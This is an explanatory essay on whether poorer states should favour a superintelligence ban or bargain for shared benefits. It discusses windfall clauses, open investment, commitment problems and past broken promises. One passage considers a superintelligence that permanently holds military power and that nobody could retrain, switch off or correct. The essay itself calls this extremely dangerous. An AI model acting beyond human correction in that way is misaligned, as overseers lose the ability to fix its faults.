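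The score for the ban deserves at least as much attention. A ten-point change in the value of dependence, the chance of catastrophe or the chance of sharing moves the score for building by only about five or six points. A ten-point change in the value of the ban moves its score by ten, because the example treats the ban as certain to work. If the ban instead had a one in five chance of failing because somebody builds superintelligence in secret, and that outcome were worth only 30 to the poorer state, the ban's score would fall to 46, the same as for building when D is 30. But a ban that came with guaranteed computing power and a vote on when to lift it might be worth 60, which would beat building even if D were 50.

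A poorer state could also try to improve what happens if countries build superintelligence. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises middle powers to demand a pause, but calls it a stopgap that the United States may refuse. It also advises them to demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush other countries. The United States could still outgrow them, but it couldn't use the system to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. If this restriction raised the value of dependence from 30 to 40, building would beat the ban in this example. Building would also beat the ban if a binding deal raised the chance of sharing from 30% to 40%, with dependence still worth 30.

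## What poorer states have asked for and whether promises to them would hold

By late November 2026, most governments of poorer states had asked for access to AI, help in learning to build and use it, and a say in the rules. These requests were closer to a binding deal on AI's benefits than to a ban on superintelligence, which none of these governments appeared to have endorsed.

### What governments have requested

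The fullest list of requests comes from the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China. Uruguay presented it in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting open to all member states. The Group asked for lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators, as well as technology transfer, fair access to data, and funding for all of this. Uruguay didn't mention superintelligence in its speech.

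In May 2026 the Group of 77 argued that voluntary approaches alone can't deal with AI's systemic risks. Yet on funding, it asked in July only for "voluntary financing options", which donors could drop at any time.

The Group also objected in May to measures that restrict flows of technology to developing countries. It probably had export controls in mind, but a superintelligence ban enforced through chip controls, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would restrict those flows too. The ban's supporters would have to convince the Group that a university in Dakar could still get the chips it needed.

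Other groups of developing countries have taken similar positions. In September 2025 the foreign ministers of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance under the UN and fair access to resources, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The South Centre, a policy organisation run by developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could end up relying on foreign AI trained on their own national data, and called for a system that shares the benefits.

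The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. The strategy sorts the risks of AI into four kinds: environmental damage, faults such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Losing control of AI is not one of the four. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund for AI. The fund would equal about 8% of what the five biggest American technology firms plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

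India hosted the largest AI summit of the period in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, but that it produced more investment than binding commitments. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Only 12 of them were African, and Nigeria, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo were not among them. On access to AI, the signatories only "take note of" a charter they call voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

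The Global Dialogue drew more countries, with delegations from 163, but it can't bind anyone either. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found emerging agreement: AI could do a great deal for development, many countries lack the means to benefit from it, governments must protect human rights and especially children, and no country can govern AI alone. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Attending such talks is expensive for some governments, and in April 2026 the Group of 77 had asked for travel support so that developing countries could send people.

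In September, Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN General Assembly's annual debate, said that 128 delegations had brought up AI, up from only five delegations four years earlier. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Congo's foreign minister as saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere. The prime minister of Belize warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on other people's technologies and rules. Both were describing weak bargaining power, but they asked for a bigger role in governing AI, not for an end to its development.

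Kenya and South Africa have come closest to supporting limits on the most advanced AI. Their leaders, along with those of Türkiye and Kazakhstan, were among the 22 who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories want mandatory safety tests before companies release advanced models. They also want UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene governments when AI passes certain levels of ability. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that India did not sign.

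Even these governments didn't ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded that every country should halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself, but he was speaking for the Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group he runs. Some politicians from poorer countries have supported strict limits as individuals. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed a 2025 appeal for international "red lines" on AI, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

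Poorer states' lack of support for a ban is weak evidence that they would oppose one. No major power has offered them a ban to sign. The Group of 77 takes its positions on AI jointly with China, so the group would find it hard to support a ban that China didn't want. Diplomats also tend to ask for things they might get, and a data centre is easier to get than a halt to AI development in California. Still, because these governments haven't supported a ban, its supporters can't claim to speak for them.

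### What people in these countries think

Polls suggest that people in poorer countries are often more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones, but most of the questions are about current AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 57% of those in emerging economies said they trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The survey was online, so it missed people without internet access, and the researchers classed China and the United Arab Emirates as emerging economies.

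Many people in poorer countries know little about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan said they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Pew also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

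An older poll about the more distant future showed a less clear pattern. In a 2019 survey for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Latin America and the Caribbean 49% expected harm, compared with 47% in North America, while 59% in East Asia expected help. Region seems to have mattered more than income. But Gallup did the survey three years before ChatGPT came out, so many of these opinions will have changed.

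Pollsters have mostly asked people in rich countries about superintelligence itself. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Pollsters do not appear to have asked Kenyans or Bangladeshis similar questions, let alone whether they would give up medicine developed by superintelligence to avoid depending on the countries that control it.

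### The case for looking further ahead

Some researchers from poorer countries think their governments are too focused on current AI. Cecil Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, who have both worked with the ILINA Program, an AI safety group in Nairobi, argue this with three co-authors in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). They define highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and thought such systems might arrive in five to ten years.

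They argue that such systems would harm poorer countries in areas where they are already weak. AI could eliminate call-centre and factory jobs and worsen armed conflict where it is already common (Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017). It could also help autocrats stay in power, manipulate people who trust technology too readily, and further marginalize local cultures. These dangers are in addition to the risk of losing control of the systems.

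Myanmar is an example of how quickly a foreign technology can change a country that isn't ready for it. Fewer than 1% of its people were online in 2011, and about 44% were by 2020. Many got news and business opportunities they had never had, but extremists also used social media to spread hatred that fed ethnic violence. This is a reason to avoid careless adoption, but it doesn't show that a ban would have been better.

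Abungu and his colleagues acknowledge that war, poverty and weak institutions take up most of these governments' attention, but they still think a general concern about AI isn't enough. They advise these governments to influence how companies develop the most capable systems. That advice is hard to follow because, as they also say, these countries have limited bargaining power. A government with little influence over a developer's research might have more luck asking for part of the profits.

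### A share of the profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to arrange this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. They suggested rates that rise like those of an income tax, and gave this illustration:

| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part it gives away |
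|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, when world output was roughly $100 trillion. Under these rates it would have owed only about $0.6 billion. If an AI company made $5 trillion in a world of the same size, it would owe $809 billion:

1% × $0.9 trillion + 20% × $4 trillion = $0.809 trillion

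That is nearly four times the official aid that rich donors gave in 2024. If every dollar went to poorer states, each of their roughly 5.4 billion people would get about $150 a year.

A company that thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of such profits gives up very little by signing the clause, and may gain goodwill. It becomes much less willing to sign once its chances improve, so the best time to ask is early.

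O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal doesn't reserve the money for poorer states, which would have to compete for it with other good causes. Enforcement would depend mostly on courts in the company's home country, probably the United States, and Congress could override the contract by law. If the company spent all its income on more data centres, it might also legally owe nothing for years.

OpenAI has already dropped a similar arrangement. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and promised everything above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with about 26% of the company. That stake may well be worth more than the old promise unless profits become gigantic, which is the case the limit was designed for. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for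 the change, and poorer states had no official part in it.

### Shares in the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom suggests that private companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation, with shares open to buyers from around the world, including foreign governments. He thinks this is more realistic than an international laboratory because it relies on existing company law and property rights. It might also make rival states less desperate to develop AGI first, since they would profit from someone else's success.

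If investment in AI companies were open to all states, poorer ones would get only the shares they could afford. Suppose the leading companies were worth $5 trillion in total. Malawi has about 0.27% of the world's people, so a stake proportional to its population would cost around $13 billion, or roughly a year's national output. India's would cost about $900 billion, more than its foreign currency reserves. Open investment would therefore help Saudi Arabia much more than Malawi unless somebody gave poorer states their shares.

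A shareholder's rights are easier to enforce than a charitable promise, because American pension funds own the same kind of shares and would object if the company stopped paying shareholders. But American courts would still decide any dispute, and a small shareholder has no say in who can use the system.

### A system that refuses to attack

In a proposal Forethought published in 2026, Tom Davidson suggests building superintelligence so that it refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In another version, the developers would also train it to ensure that other countries kept equal access to the best AI.

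Davidson wrote for middle powers such as Britain and Japan, which he thinks should bargain with their chips, their diplomatic support and the threat of turning to China. Poorer states have little of this leverage. They might benefit anyway, because a system that refuses to attack any country protects Malawi without any extra work. Small states gained in the same way from the Montreal Protocol's fund. But a deal might protect only the countries that signed it.

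The basic version would do nothing about neglect. A system could respect Malawi's borders perfectly while its owners never sold Malawi anything.

The system itself would enforce the limit, so no outside court would have to. Davidson acknowledges that the United States would have to be unable to get around the limit by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one or bombing its data centres. That means permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which he says might seem insane to Americans. It would also be extremely dangerous if the machine turned out to have some other fault, because nobody could correct it.

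### Why a strong state's promise may be worth little

All three proposals require an agreement to last after one side has become strong enough to ignore it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains this difficulty, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, it will be able to demand a better settlement later, and there is no world government to hold it to the first. The other may therefore fight now, even if the rising state sincerely promises to keep the original settlement.

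Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger of war is greatest when power shifts far and quickly. The rising state might then be unable to offer enough now to compensate the other side for what it will lose later.

Suppose a group of poorer states and a controlling power divide 100 a year, and the group can currently get 50. Once the power has superintelligence, the group could force it to hand over no more than 10. If the power broke a promise, it would lose 5 because other partners would trust it less. The group can then count on at most 15 a year, whatever the power has promised. If the power promised 50, it would gain 40 by paying 10 instead and lose only 5.

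To make up the difference, the power would have to pay the group 35 in advance for each later year. It could pay for one year out of its own 50, but not two. It could pay for more years by giving the group shares of its future wealth, but then the group would be relying on another promise.

In Fearon's account, the weaker side may start a war to prevent a shift in power. Few poorer states could do that against a country that controls superintelligence, and trying would be a disaster. A ban on superintelligence could prevent the shift without a war, so even a government that would rather share in superintelligence might support a ban if it didn't trust the offer to share. A ban is also a promise, but it is more believable than a promise from a state that no longer has an equal, because the United States and China would have to keep it while each could still hurt the other.

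Russia broke a promise of this kind to Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Ukraine probably couldn't have launched most of those weapons, but they had drawn the attention of all three governments. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

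### How rich countries have kept earlier promises

A strong state may keep a promise to a weaker one for decades because doing so requires little sacrifice, but a new president can bring the promise into doubt. In 1977 the United States agreed to give Panama control of the Panama Canal, and it did so on 31 December 1999, although Panama could never have forced it to. The Senate had ratified the treaty, and the canal had become less important to the US Navy, whose biggest ships no longer fitted through it. In January 2025, though, Donald Trump said that the United States was taking the canal back.

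Promises of money have a worse record. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. By the OECD's count they managed $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Much of this was loans, and Oxfam put the true value of the 2022 support at no more than $35 billion. In 2024 developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. A few months later the United States cancelled $4 billion in unpaid pledges to the UN's Green Climate Fund.

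Rich countries kept their climate promise late, but $100 billion a year is a substantial sum. The relative strength of the countries involved barely changed in those years, and rich countries had a selfish reason to keep the promise, since emissions in India warm Europe too. If superintelligence removed both conditions, a similar promise would probably fare worse.

COVID-19 vaccines are a closer comparison, because they were new, scarce and urgently needed in the countries that made them. Rich governments bought most of the early supply. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. By then about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had had at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

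A poorer state caused part of the delay. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. When infections surged in India in early 2021, the Indian government held back the company's exports for months to protect its own people, as almost any government would have done. The contract made little difference because India controlled the factory and could decide who got the vaccine. The same could happen with computing power if it were scarce.

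### Ways to make a promise hold

Owning shares now is better than a promise of money later, because a government that wanted to take the shares back would have to do so openly. The freezing of Afghanistan's reserves shows that governments can still act against foreign owners. Russia's case is more encouraging for owners. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022, but by the end of 2025 they had still not confiscated the money itself, partly because they feared scaring off other foreign investors. A country that controlled superintelligence might no longer need those investors.

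Taxes can also shrink foreigners' shares without anyone seizing them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes it considered unfair. Congress dropped the tax increase after the other large Western economies agreed to exempt American companies from some of a global minimum tax. Poorer states would have had much less to offer in return.

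Poorer states could instead ask for assets on their own soil, though a government that seized a data centre might end up without a working model. Davidson suggests that middle powers demand "kill switches", the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to AI. Even Japan would find this very hard to get, and for most poorer states it is impossible. Threatening to destroy another country's most valuable property could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

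Limits built into the system would be the best protection if outsiders could check them. An inspector can test how a model behaves, but Davidson points out that the inspector would also have to confirm that no group of people, even with help from other AI systems, could overpower the model. He compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He therefore recommends starting with smaller demands, such as seeing the rules that govern the AI that the American government uses and requiring military AI to obey international law.

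The UN institution that Kenya and South Africa want governments to consider could help check rules like these, but it would need American cooperation, which looks unlikely. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump again rejected international control a year later.

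Vaccine funding offers a more practical method. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, set up in 2006, sells bonds backed by governments' legally binding pledges to pay over long periods, some lasting 20 years or more. Poorer countries get vaccines straight away, and the donors owe the money to investors in London and New York, on whom they are much less willing to default. Poorer states could similarly sell part of the payments promised to them under a windfall clause. Investors would pay far less than face value because the profits might never come, but the poorer states would have the money before the balance of power shifted.

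Help delivered in advance avoids the commitment problem, because the United States can't take back a power line in Malawi or a trained regulator in Accra. This makes the Group of 77's requests seem shrewder than they do at first. Some of this help would keep its value longer than the rest. Superintelligence might make a newly trained programmer's skills worthless within a few years, but a country would need electricity to run any AI it could get.
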